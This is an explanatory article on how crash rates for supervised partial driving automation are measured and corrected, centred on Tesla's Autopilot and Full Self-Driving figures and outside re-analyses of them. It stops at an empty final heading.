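# Crash data on whether supervised partial automation improves road safety

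## What partial automation is and how crash rates are measured

Partial automation is driver assistance that steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. By 2023 more than half of the new models on sale in the United States offered it as standard or optional equipment, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research body that US insurers fund. Carmakers and safety researchers disagree about whether it prevents crashes.

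There are reasons to expect partial automation to improve safety. Cars under adaptive cruise control, one of its two components, follow at longer distances and change lanes less often, and automatic steering could in theory keep a car from drifting out of its lane. But a car that mostly drives itself is boring to supervise, and IIHS warns that drivers come to trust it too much and stop paying attention. Most of the evidence on which effect is larger consists of crash rates.

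### What the driver and the system each do

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows to keep a gap to the car ahead. Lane centring makes continual small steering corrections to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The driver has to do everything else, including noticing what the system has missed, judging whether its response is right, and braking or steering when it is not.

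The usual terms for driving automation come from the engineering body SAE, whose *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels. *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, describes them in plainer words. At Level 0 the car gives at most momentary help, such as a warning or an emergency stop. A Level 1 system continuously handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system, or partial automation, handles both. The chart summarizes the driver's role at Levels 0 through 2 as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 system would need none anywhere.

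The level describes the feature in use at a given moment rather than the car, so a car with a Level 2 system is at Level 2 only while that system is engaged. A person who fails to perform the driver's role is still the driver. SAE gives the example of someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control.

Crash-avoidance features are separate from partial automation, although carmakers usually sell them in the same package. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), for example, brakes only when a collision looks imminent. SAE excludes such features from its definition of driving automation because they act only for a moment and don't change the driver's task. IIHS notes that most people leave AEB on all the time, whereas they have to switch partial automation on for a particular stretch of road, and most do so only occasionally.

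At the other end are driverless cars such as Waymo's taxis, which operate at Level 4. Their safety record has no direct bearing on partial automation because they have no supervising driver whose attention or distraction could affect whether a crash happens. Private buyers cannot get such a car. NHTSA states that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times.

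Six partial automation systems recur in the crash research. Tesla's Autopilot, which dates from 2015, is mainly a highway system. Tesla's later Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets. Despite the name, FSD is a Level 2 system in customers' cars. Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading, and Lambert reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026) that Tesla now sells the product there as Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla's target for unsupervised driving in customers' cars is the second quarter of 2027, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026). Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and BMW's Driving Assistant Plus are older and simpler, and there are years of insurance and police records on them. GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise let drivers take their hands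 off the wheel on mapped highways, while a camera checks that they are looking ahead.

### Building a crash rate

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives round figures for the US of about 6.7 million police-recorded crashes a year over some 3.2 trillion miles, or 2.1 crashes per million miles. Analysts have to choose which crashes to count, how to measure exposure and what to compare the rate with, and each choice can change the answer.

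Crash rates depend on which crashes are counted. The widest category in official statistics is police-reported crashes, which leaves out many that nobody reports to the police. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, put the US rate for 2013 at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or 382 after allowing for unreported ones. Estimates of the gap vary widely. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) cites a survey in which 24% of crashes with only property damage were not reported to the police, while *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) cites an older NHTSA estimate of 60%. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically report every bump will therefore look less safe than it is when compared with police statistics.

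Counts of narrower crash categories miss fewer cases. In a tow-away crash, at least one vehicle is towed from the scene. An airbag crash is usually more violent, and the car can record it, so the count does not depend on anyone calling the police. Injury and fatal crashes matter most but are the rarest. In 2013 there were 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Results for one category cannot safely be applied to another. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations from researchers at universities, insurers and driverless-car companies, advises caution because minor and severe crashes often have different causes. For example, a system could prevent many low-speed collisions without preventing any deaths.

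A collision between two cars may appear as one crash in a national total, but it counts as two when crashes are counted by vehicle. Anyone comparing a carmaker's fleet with the national figure has to use the same unit for both.

Miles driven are the natural measure of exposure, but often only the manufacturer knows them. Insurers instead use the insured vehicle year, which is one car insured for one year. This works well as long as cars with and without partial automation are driven similar distances. If the people who pay extra for partial automation have long highway commutes, their cars will have more chances to crash in a year, and a rate per vehicle year won't account for that.

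Finally, interpreting the rate requires a comparison group, or benchmark, such as all US drivers, the same model without the system, or the same car with the system off. Dividing the rate by the benchmark's rate gives the rate ratio, where 0.8 means 20% fewer crashes per mile than the benchmark and 1 means no difference.

### Confounding and standardisation

A rate ratio below 1 does not show that the system caused the difference, because the groups may differ in some other way that affects crashes. This distortion is called confounding. Road type is the most likely confounder with partial automation, because drivers use it mostly on highways, which have no junctions or pedestrians and fewer crashes per mile.

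Suppose a system has no effect on safety. With or without it, cars crash once per million miles on highways and three times per million miles on streets. Drivers use it mostly on highways.

| Invented example | System engaged | Driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Highway miles | 9 million | 3 million |
| Highway crashes | 9 | 3 |
| Street miles | 1 million | 7 million |
| Street crashes | 3 | 21 |
| All crashes per million miles | 1.2 | 2.4 |

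The rate ratio is 0.5, so the useless system appears to halve the crash rate. The invented mileages are plausible. Goodall cites a study, mostly of Teslas, in which 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of manually driven miles.

Standardisation removes this distortion by recalculating one group's crash rate as if it had driven the other group's mix of roads. Multiplying the system's crash rate on each type of road by the share of manual miles on that type, then adding the results, gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 crashes per million miles. This equals the manual rate, so the ratio returns to 1 and the apparent benefit disappears.

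The calculation needs a separate crash rate for each type of road. Where a company publishes only one overall figure, an analyst has to borrow the relation between road types from some other source, as Goodall does. If streets have *k* times the crash rate of highways, and a share *p* of the system's miles is on highways, then

highway rate = overall rate ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *k*).

With the invented figures and the correct *k* of 3, this gives 1.2 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 1, as it should. An analyst who borrowed a *k* of 2 would get a highway rate of 1.09, a standardised rate of 1.85 and a rate ratio of 0.77. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that the system, which has no effect, prevents nearly a quarter of crashes.

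The right value of *k* also depends on which crashes are counted. Goodall takes his value from a project that put cameras and sensors in the cars of about 3,500 US drivers between 2012 and 2014, and so recorded crashes that nobody reported.

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Highways | Other roads |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes, including minor ones | 955 | 3,231 |
| Serious enough to report to police, or worse | 386 | 776 |
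| Airbag deployed | 29 | 26 |

With these crash rates, the useless system in the invented example would appear to prevent 54% of all crashes and 36% of those serious enough to report, but to increase airbag crashes by 7%. So the objection that a system's lower crash rate only reflects highway driving may hold for one crash measure but not another.

Road type is only one of several confounders, and standardisation can correct only for those that have been measured. Cars with partial automation tend to be newer, and their owners may be older or richer than the average driver. People may also switch the system off when rain or roadworks make driving harder, so the hardest miles are counted as manual driving.

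### Small counts and zero counts

The airbag figures in that table rest on very few crashes. The project covered about 35 million miles, so the rate for all roads together, 27 airbag crashes per 100 million miles, represents about nine crashes, only three or so of them on highways. Counts this small can vary widely by chance. For three observed crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is about 0.6 to 9, which would put the highway rate somewhere between 6 and 90 per 100 million miles.

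For larger counts, the margin of error is about two divided by the square root of the number of events, so 100 crashes give a rate to within about 20%. Precision therefore depends on the number of crashes, and more miles help only by producing more crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate like the US average to within 20% would require 96 deaths, and therefore about 8.8 billion miles of driving.

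If the true rate is *r* events per mile, the chance of seeing none in *N* miles is (1 − *r*)^*N*, which is very close to e^(−*rN*) when *r* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, so zero events in *N* miles is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*N*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations without a death, and it applies equally to cars. A system with 100 million miles and no deaths could still have a true rate of 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the 2013 US average. Showing that it was no worse than that average would take 275 million miles without a death.

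In 2016, driving enough test miles to measure safety seemed hopeless. Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years. Mileage is less of an obstacle now. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. But zero reported crashes is weak evidence of safety unless someone searched thoroughly for crashes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends first asking how thoroughly anyone looked, and when cars are privately owned, the carmaker may never hear of a crash.

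### Three questions that people run together

"Partial automation makes driving safer" can mean at least three things, and no single kind of data can test them all.

The claim that partial automation improves road safety can mean that cars equipped with the system crash less than similar cars without it. Insurance claims and police reports suit this question because researchers can find out what equipment a car had, though generally not whether the system was on. If drivers use the system for a tenth of their miles and it halves their crashes over those miles, their total crashes fall by only about 5%, assuming crashes are spread evenly over all miles. A difference that small is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between cars and their owners.

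The claim that partial automation improves safety can also mean that driving with the system engaged is safer than driving the same car by hand. This is what most owners want to know, and finding out requires data on both crashes and miles driven, split by whether the system was on. For the most part, only manufacturers have that data. The crash reports they must file under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cover crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds, but the order does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate crash rates. It is also hard to classify a crash as "on" or "off" if the driver took over two seconds before impact. Scanlon and colleagues limited their recommendations mainly to Level 4 cars, partly because intermittent use and a human who can take over make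 Level 3 hard to evaluate. Both problems are at least as bad at Level 2.

Another possible claim is that partial automation adds to the safety benefit of automatic emergency braking (AEB). Since cars usually have both or neither, comparing those two groups would count any benefit of AEB as a benefit of partial automation. A fair test compares cars that have only AEB with cars that have both. Insurance and police data allow this where a carmaker has sold the same model in both versions. A manufacturer's own records can also isolate the effect of partial automation, provided that AEB stays on during manual driving. Goodall points out that in Teslas it does unless the driver turns it off.

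Comparing a carmaker's fleet with the average US driver does not answer these questions, because the average car is older, often has no AEB and travels a different mix of roads. Mileage figures can make such a comparison look more rigorous than it is. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that dividing by miles fixes one weakness of raw crash counts but does not account for differences in location, road type and operating conditions. Studies of driver attention and investigations of single crashes do not provide crash rates, but they help explain them, particularly by showing whether the driver was supervising.

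## Tesla's Autopilot figures from 2017 to 2025 and the attempts to correct them

The best-known early claim for Autopilot came from an investigation of a fatal crash. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA looked for a defect in the system, identified none and closed the case in January 2017. In its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), NHTSA wrote that Teslas' crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent" after they received Autosteer, the lane-centring half of Autopilot. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, repeated the figure on Twitter.

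The figure covers 43,781 Model S and Model X cars with the Autopilot package. Tesla released Autosteer as a software update in October 2015, so many owners had already driven their cars without it. NHTSA's investigators calculated the number of crashes per mile in which an airbag deployed, before and after the update. The second rate includes miles driven with Autosteer off. So even a sound version of this comparison would have tested whether cars with Autosteer crash less, rather than whether driving with it engaged is safer.

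### The missing miles behind the 40% claim

NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the mileage. They became public two years later in Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The Maryland firm had requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2017, and it sued when it had received no decision by late June. NHTSA then refused the request because it thought disclosure would harm Tesla's competitive position. Government lawyers released the data in November 2018, after the court issued an opinion against NHTSA.

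The totals give a 39% drop in the rate of airbag crashes, from 1.33 per million miles before Autosteer (86 crashes in 64.8 million miles) to 0.81 after it (192 in 235.9 million miles). But the 64.8 million leaves out a great deal of driving. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when it received Autosteer. Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before the update and the next one after it. When the two readings matched, the mileage at the update was clear. When they differed, or the first was missing, NHTSA ignored the miles it could not assign to either period.

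| Mileage records around the update | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two matching readings | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the reading after the update | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

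The 14,260 cars in the third row added 15 crashes but no miles to the "before" rate. For the 8,881 cars in the second row, the gaps between readings add up to about 59 million miles, nearly as many as NHTSA counted for the whole fleet before Autosteer. If half of those miles were driven before the update, the 39% drop in the crash rate shrinks to about 21%, and if all of them were, it becomes a 17% increase. Neither calculation includes any miles the 14,260 cars drove without Autosteer.

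Only the 5,714 cars with matching readings have complete records, and their crash rate rose by 59% after the update, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is weak evidence that Autosteer caused crashes. There were only 96 crashes in all, so the 95% range for the increase is roughly 4% to 140%, even allowing only for chance. Cars wrecked before the update never received Autosteer, so their crashes are missing from the "before" figures, which makes Autosteer look worse. However, some of the cars lacked automatic emergency braking during part of the earlier period, which biases the comparison in Autosteer's favor.

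Quality Control Systems Corp. had doubts about the records too. In its statistical model, cars with more miles were less likely to have had an airbag crash, the opposite of what one would expect. This might be because crashed cars sat in repair shops instead of being driven, or because the data were bad. The firm also questioned how Tesla could know of every airbag crash, since a severe crash on a remote road may stop the car from transmitting data. It pointed out that NHTSA could have requested data on Teslas of the same models and years that never had Autopilot, to use as a natural control group.

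By May 2018, before it released the data, NHTSA had called its own assessment "cursory". The re-analysis leaves no reason to believe the 40% figure, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

### What the quarterly reports counted

Tesla began publishing its own figures in short quarterly reports in October 2018. The first report counted both accidents and "crash-like" events, meaning near misses, according to Fox Business' *Tesla Autopilot drives better than humans, company stats reveal*. Tesla later narrowed its definition to crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, which in practice meant nearly any crash at about 12 mph or more. Kane (2024) quotes the full definition in *Tesla Autopilot Crash Data Shows Little To No Improvement For 2023*.

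Two of Tesla's rules for counting crashes were reasonable and did not favor Autopilot. Tesla counted a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on at impact or had switched off less than five seconds before. Drivers who see a collision coming usually brake or grab the wheel, which turns the system off, so without this rule many of Autopilot's failures would have counted as manual crashes. Tesla also included crashes regardless of fault, and it stated that in more than 35% of Autopilot crashes another vehicle had hit the Tesla from behind.

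The comparison with the US average was much less careful. In *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), Tesla wrote that Autopilot was about ten times safer than that average and about five times safer than a Tesla driven without it. It also called it "morally indefensible" not to offer such systems to more people. But in the US comparison, Tesla counted crashes violent enough to set off a restraint for its own cars, while the national figure covered police-reported crashes, most of which damage only property.

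In the naturalistic driving study described earlier, which put cameras in ordinary drivers' cars, drivers had an airbag crash about once every 3.7 million miles. Tesla's first figure for Autopilot was one crash every 3.3 million miles. The definition of a crash could therefore account for most of a tenfold advantage, even before adjusting for road type, vehicle age or the driver. These figures don't show that Autopilot was no better than average, because the study recorded very few airbag crashes and Tesla's count includes other restraints.

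Some differences in how crashes were counted made Tesla look worse by comparison. National figures omit unreported crashes, which make up as many as half of all crashes by some estimates cited in Tesla's impact report for 2020, and they may count a two-car collision only once. It is hard to tell how much of Tesla's apparent advantage remains after all these corrections, because the company published only the average distance between crashes, not crash counts or total mileage.

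### The figures from 2018 to 2025

The comparison between Teslas with and without Autopilot is better, since both groups are fairly new cars and crashes are defined the same way in both.

| Quarter | Million miles per crash with Autopilot | Million miles per crash without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2018 | 3.35 | 1.92 | 1.7 |
| Q4 2022 | 4.85 | 1.40 | 3.5 |
| Q1 2024 | 7.63 | 0.96 | 8.0 |
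| Q3 2024 | 7.08 | 1.29 | 5.5 |
| Q1 2025 | 7.44 | 1.51 | 4.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 6.36 | 0.99 | 6.4 |

*Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts* (Kothari, 2024) gives the figure of 7.08 million miles for the third quarter of 2024, and the late 2022 figure comes from Tesla's own statement. The other four are from *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* (Nedelea, 2025). Over the same seven years, Tesla's figure for the US average rose from 0.48 to 0.70 million miles per crash.

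Tesla's reported miles per crash with Autopilot in use roughly doubled between 2018 and early 2024 and then slipped. In each of the first three quarters of 2025, the figure was lower than a year earlier. Comparing the figures over time requires the mix of roads and drivers to stay the same, and the 10% fall between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 could easily come from people using Autopilot in harder places. Electrek's *Tesla's Autopilot safety data is getting worse* therefore goes too far when it concludes that the system itself was deteriorating and argues that comparing Autopilot with its own past is the only sound use of the reports.

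The ratio is even less informative. It rose from 5.5 to 6.4 during that same year because crashes per mile increased in both groups, but faster in manual driving. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, miles per crash in manual driving rose by 58%. Drivers don't normally become that much safer in a year, and outsiders can't find out what changed without crash counts or mileage.

Tesla published these reports irregularly, with gaps of about a year that drew complaints in Electrek's *Tesla hasn't released Autopilot safety data in a year* and other coverage. In November 2025 Tesla replaced the series with a report on Full Self-Driving that has separate rates for highways and other roads. InsideEVs reported that the company has since dropped the Autopilot name from its standard driver assistance.

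### The revision of January 2023

Between January 5 and January 8, 2023, Tesla revised its past reports, saying it had found double-counted crashes, events in which no restraint had deployed, and invalid or duplicated mileage records. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compares the new rates with the old ones, which the Internet Archive had preserved. Goodall discloses that he has worked as a paid expert witness for people suing Tesla, though the rates he compares are all Tesla's own.

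The revision changed Autopilot's reported crash rate modestly, lowering it by 3.6% on average. Changes in individual quarters ranged from an 11% decrease to a 13% increase. Until early 2021, Tesla had reported two rates for manual driving, one with crash-avoidance features on and one with them off. The revision merged these into a single rate for all driving without Autopilot.

A merged rate should be close to the rate for the larger group, which should be the group driving with the features on. In a Tesla, automatic emergency braking comes back on at the start of every drive, even if the driver had turned it off. In a 2016 survey of cars of various makes at service departments, 93% of front crash prevention systems were switched on. Yet Tesla's merged rate was close to the rate with the features off. In eight of the 11 quarters it was higher than both of the old rates, though often only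 slightly. An average of the two could not be higher than both unless the underlying data had also changed.

| Crashes per 100 million miles, Q1 2021 | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 23.9 | 21.6 |
| Manual, crash-avoidance features on | 48.8 | – |
| Manual, crash-avoidance features off | 102.2 | – |
| All manual driving | – | 101.6 |

Before the revision, the figures for that quarter showed a crash rate 51% lower with Autopilot than with ordinary manual driving, and after it they showed a rate 79% lower.

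Goodall considers several explanations. Tesla can't have counted driving as "with active safety features" only when every feature was running, because one of them works only below 10 mph and another only above 40 mph. Tesla may have used some other rule for sorting the miles, which outsiders can't reconstruct, or the revised rates may leave out part of the driving with the features on. Goodall thinks the pattern fits this last explanation best, but he draws no firm conclusion, and the published averages don't allow one. The manual rates Tesla has published since 2023 may therefore be too high, which would exaggerate Autopilot's advantage.

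### Goodall's correction for road type and driver age

In his earlier paper, Goodall used the rates from before the revision. Over the 11 quarters from mid-2018 to early 2021, Autopilot's crash rate was on average 43% lower than the rate for manual driving with crash-avoidance features on. This is the right comparison for finding out what Autopilot adds to automatic emergency braking.

Goodall then standardised both rates to the mix of roads in the naturalistic study, where 28% of miles were on highways. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles, with 93% of its miles on highways. Goodall assumed that crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile on other roads. Autopilot's highway rate was then 23.9 ÷ (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01), or 22.3, and its rate on other roads was 2.01 times that, or 44.9. With 28% of miles on highways and 72% elsewhere, its overall rate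 becomes 38.6. The manual rate rose only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5, because Tesla owners driving by hand already used a similar mix of roads. The adjustment reduced Autopilot's advantage over manual driving from 51% to 22%.

His last step was to account for drivers' age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, 48% were between 55 and 74, compared with 27% of US licence holders. Fewer than 1% were under 25, the age group with the highest crash rate, compared with 12% of licence holders.

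| Average over 11 quarters | Autopilot crashes per 100 million miles | Manual crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot's apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's published rates | 27.6 | 48.7 | 43% |
| After adjusting for road type | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10% |
| After adjusting for road type and age | about 49 | about 55 | 10% |

The age adjustment raised both rates by about 11% and left the relative gap between them unchanged. Goodall had no separate age data for people using Autopilot and people driving by hand, so he had to assume their ages were the same. The adjustment matters for comparing Teslas with the general public, which includes far more young drivers. It cannot show whether, for example, older owners use Autopilot more than younger ones.

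The 10% is an average over quarters that varied widely. After the adjustment for road type, Autopilot did 32% better than manual driving in early 2020 but 9% worse in the last quarter of 2019. The figure is also much less precise than it looks, because Tesla had published nothing about road type and Goodall had to take every adjustment factor from other sources. The shares of highway driving come from an unpublished 2018 report on a few dozen cars, 25 of them Teslas, with many of the miles driven in and around Boston. That report recorded speed limits rather than road types, so he treated every road with a limit of 55 mph or more as a highway. Studies of other carmakers' systems found similar shares, so this borrowed input is less worrying than the other.

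The factor of 2.01 is much less certain. It comes from crashes in the naturalistic study that were serious enough to report to the police, the category Goodall judged closest to Tesla's definition. Repeating his calculation with other crash categories from the same study gives very different results.

| Crashes used to compare roads | Rate on other roads ÷ rate on highways | Autopilot's adjusted crash rate |
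|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployed | 0.90 | 47% lower than manual |
| Severe, including all airbag crashes | 1.83 | 15% lower |
| Severe or police-reportable (Goodall's choice) | 2.01 | 10% lower |
| All, including minor ones | 3.38 | 30% higher |

At a factor of 2.33 the benefit disappears. Police-reportable crashes also may not have been the best match for Tesla's count. Drivers in the study had 668 of them per 100 million miles, while Teslas driven by hand had 49 crashes over the same distance. Newer cars and older drivers are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Tesla's rate is closer to the study's 27 airbag crashes per 100 million miles, but using that category would mean relying on a ratio based on a handful of crashes.

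Applying Goodall's road adjustment to Tesla's revised rates for the same 11 quarters gives Autopilot a crash rate about 40% lower than manual driving, rather than 10% lower with the original rates. Nearly all of the change comes from the merged manual rate that Goodall could not explain.

Other biases remain within each type of road. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a highway, when crashes are more likely, and the five-second rule counts only some of the resulting crashes. Autopilot is therefore probably used for the easier miles even on highways, so correcting for road type alone may still overstate its safety. Traffic could bias the result in either direction, since heavy congestion may cause more crashes per mile and Goodall had no data on how much congestion each group drove in.

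Tesla's published advantage therefore did not measure Autopilot's effect on safety. Much of it may reflect where people used the system, and the revised figures also contain an unexplained change in the crash rate for manual driving. But the corrections don't show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous. The adjusted result can be a large benefit or a moderate harm, depending on a ratio that others measured in different cars several years earlier. Settling the question would have required crash counts and mileage by road type from Tesla's own fleet.

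## Tesla's Full Self-Driving report compared with the US average

The report that replaced Tesla's quarterly Autopilot figures in November 2025 covers only FSD. Tesla reported 5.1 million miles of FSD driving per major collision, meaning a crash in which an airbag or another one-use restraint deploys. It put the US average at 699,000 miles, which makes the FSD figure 7.3 times as high. For minor collisions, the figures were 1.5 million miles for FSD and 229,000 for the US average. Goodall, whose corrections of the Autopilot figures appear above, told Hawkins in *Tesla is getting better about reporting FSD crash data* that FSD seemed to be doing fairly well "on the surface", but he put little faith in numbers that nobody outside Tesla had verified.

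The new report is still better than the old series because it gives separate rates for each type of road and excludes Autopilot miles. By February 2026 Tesla had also released the crash counts and mileage that the old reports lacked. In the United States and Canada there were 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles driven with FSD, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). With that many collisions, chance could shift the rate by only about 7% either way. The serious doubts are about which crashes Tesla counts and what it compares them with.

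Tesla's claimed advantage has grown over time. By February the ratio had risen from 7.3 to 8.0, and more than half of that increase came from a lower US average, 660,000 miles per collision, rather than from better results with FSD. The FSD figure had reached 5.5 million miles by July, according to *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) from IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. Tesla critic Brad Munchen writes in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, in his newsletter Motorhead (2026), that by late November Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. He also notes that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in the first report to 42% in the October 2026 report. This shift lowers the overall figure, so the rise through July may understate any improvement on a given kind of road.

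### How Tesla calculates the US average

Tesla can't collect crash data from other companies' cars, so it calculates the US average from government statistics. It divides the miles that all US vehicles travel in a year, which the Federal Highway Administration publishes, by the estimated number of vehicles in tow-away crashes. That estimate comes from NHTSA's Crash Investigation Sampling System, a sample of police-reported crashes in which a tow truck removed at least one passenger vehicle. In the February figures, 3.3 trillion miles divided by nearly 5 million vehicles gives one vehicle in a tow-away crash per 660,000 miles.

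Tesla considered two other federal sources. One samples police-reported crashes of every kind, about 72% of which involved only property damage in 2023, and the other covers only fatal crashes. Tow-away crashes are more like the crashes Tesla counts in its own fleet than those in either source, so the choice of database was sensible.

The next step is to split the average by road type. The federal sources don't divide roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla borrows the proportions from its own cars when people drive them by hand:

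US highway rate = US overall rate × (manual Tesla highway rate ÷ manual Tesla overall rate).

It does the same for other roads. The November 2025 results appear in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique by Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specializes in autonomous vehicle safety.

| November 2025 | Miles per major collision with FSD | US average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All roads | 5.1 million | 699,000 | 7.3 |
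| Highways | 8.9 million | 1.5 million | 5.9 |
| Other roads | – | 505,000 | about 5, by Tesla's claim |

FSD's advantage on all roads combined is larger than its advantage on either kind of road because of the confounding by road type described in the first section. About 64% of FSD miles were on highways, whereas the three US figures are consistent with one another only if highways account for about 42% of miles. If FSD had driven that mix of roads, its advantage would have been less than sixfold, so the sevenfold headline claim was too high even by Tesla's own figures.

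The borrowed proportions may add a smaller error. In the naturalistic study that Goodall used, highways made up 28% of ordinary drivers' miles. If that is closer to the national mix than the 42% used in Tesla's estimate, US drivers go about 13% farther between crashes on each kind of road than Tesla estimates. However, the study and Tesla may define highways differently.

Koopman objects that Tesla's definition of a highway is vague. Tesla refers to map data, the number of lanes and controlled access, but gives no rule. In one set of Pennsylvania figures, state highways without controlled access had 6.5 times the death rate per mile of the state's turnpike, so it matters a good deal which of these roads Tesla counts as highways. Koopman also compares Tesla's threefold difference in crash rates between highways and other roads with NHTSA's finding that death rates are nearly twice as high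 on rural roads as on urban ones, and sees a large discrepancy. This argument is weaker, because many rural roads aren't highways by Tesla's definition, and deaths need not follow the same pattern as airbag crashes.

Tesla's US average for minor collisions is based less directly on US data. Tesla estimated it by applying the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars to the national figure for major collisions, without using a national count of minor ones.

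Because of this borrowing, the comparison with the US average on any one kind of road is really the comparison within Tesla's fleet multiplied by a constant. Substituting the formula above gives

FSD's highway advantage = (manual Tesla highway rate ÷ FSD highway rate) × (US overall rate ÷ manual Tesla overall rate).

The first factor compares FSD with manual driving in Teslas. It was 1.8 in the November figures, since manually driven Teslas with crash-avoidance features went about 5 million highway miles per major collision. The second factor, about 3.3, is the apparent advantage of a manually driven Tesla over the average American vehicle, and it doesn't involve FSD. In the February totals, manually driven Teslas with those features went 2.2 million miles per collision, against 660,000 for the country, which is the same ratio. Most objections to Tesla's US average are attempts to explain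 this second factor.

### Airbag crashes and tow-away crashes

Tesla's executives claimed an even larger advantage before the new report came out. In July 2025, chief financial officer Vaibhav Taneja told investors that a car on FSD was ten times safer. Board chair Robyn Denholm repeated the figure at a shareholder meeting in November, where Elon Musk showed a chart with the figure "85% less crashes", based on the revised method. Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy examined these claims in a Reuters investigation in May 2026, which the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2026) also ran.

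Tesla's comparison favors FSD in two ways. Reuters' main criticism was that Tesla compares restraint deployments in its own cars with tow-away crashes nationwide, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. The federal method also counts every vehicle in a tow-away crash. If one car is towed and the other drives off with a dented bumper, both go into the US total, but a Tesla with a dented bumper would not count as a major collision.

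The same federal data record whether an airbag deployed, which allows a closer comparison. Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute and a former NHTSA statistician, made that comparison for Reuters and found that the tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold. Two other traffic-safety researchers checked his calculation and agreed with it.

Benedetti does not conclude that FSD makes driving three times safer, because he corrected only one of several flaws. The tenfold figure pooled FSD with Autopilot, so it included many easy highway miles. The Teslas were still much newer than the average vehicle, and their drivers still chose when to use the system. A person also supervised every mile, so even a flawless comparison would measure a driver and FSD together, rather than FSD alone.

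Tesla's November revision removed Autopilot but still compared airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. If Benedetti's correction is about the right size for the newer figures, the eightfold advantage reported in February 2026 falls to roughly two and a half times. This estimate is approximate because he was correcting the older claim.

The correction also nearly accounts for the factor of 3.3. If crashes were counted the same way, Teslas driven by hand would have airbag crashes about as often as the average US vehicle. That would be a poor result for cars so much newer than average, so the correction may be somewhat too large. Tesla counts crashes in which any one-use restraint deploys, such as a seat-belt tensioner, and a federal count of airbag crashes would leave some of these out.

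Other features of the method also bias the comparison against FSD. Tesla divides the miles driven by all vehicles, including freight trucks and motorcycles, by a crash count that leaves out any crash in which no passenger vehicle needed a tow. This makes the average vehicle look safer than it is. Crashes not reported to the police have the same effect, but they are presumably less common when a car can't be driven away, so they probably offset only a small part of the advantage Tesla gains from the mismatch.

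### New cars and old cars

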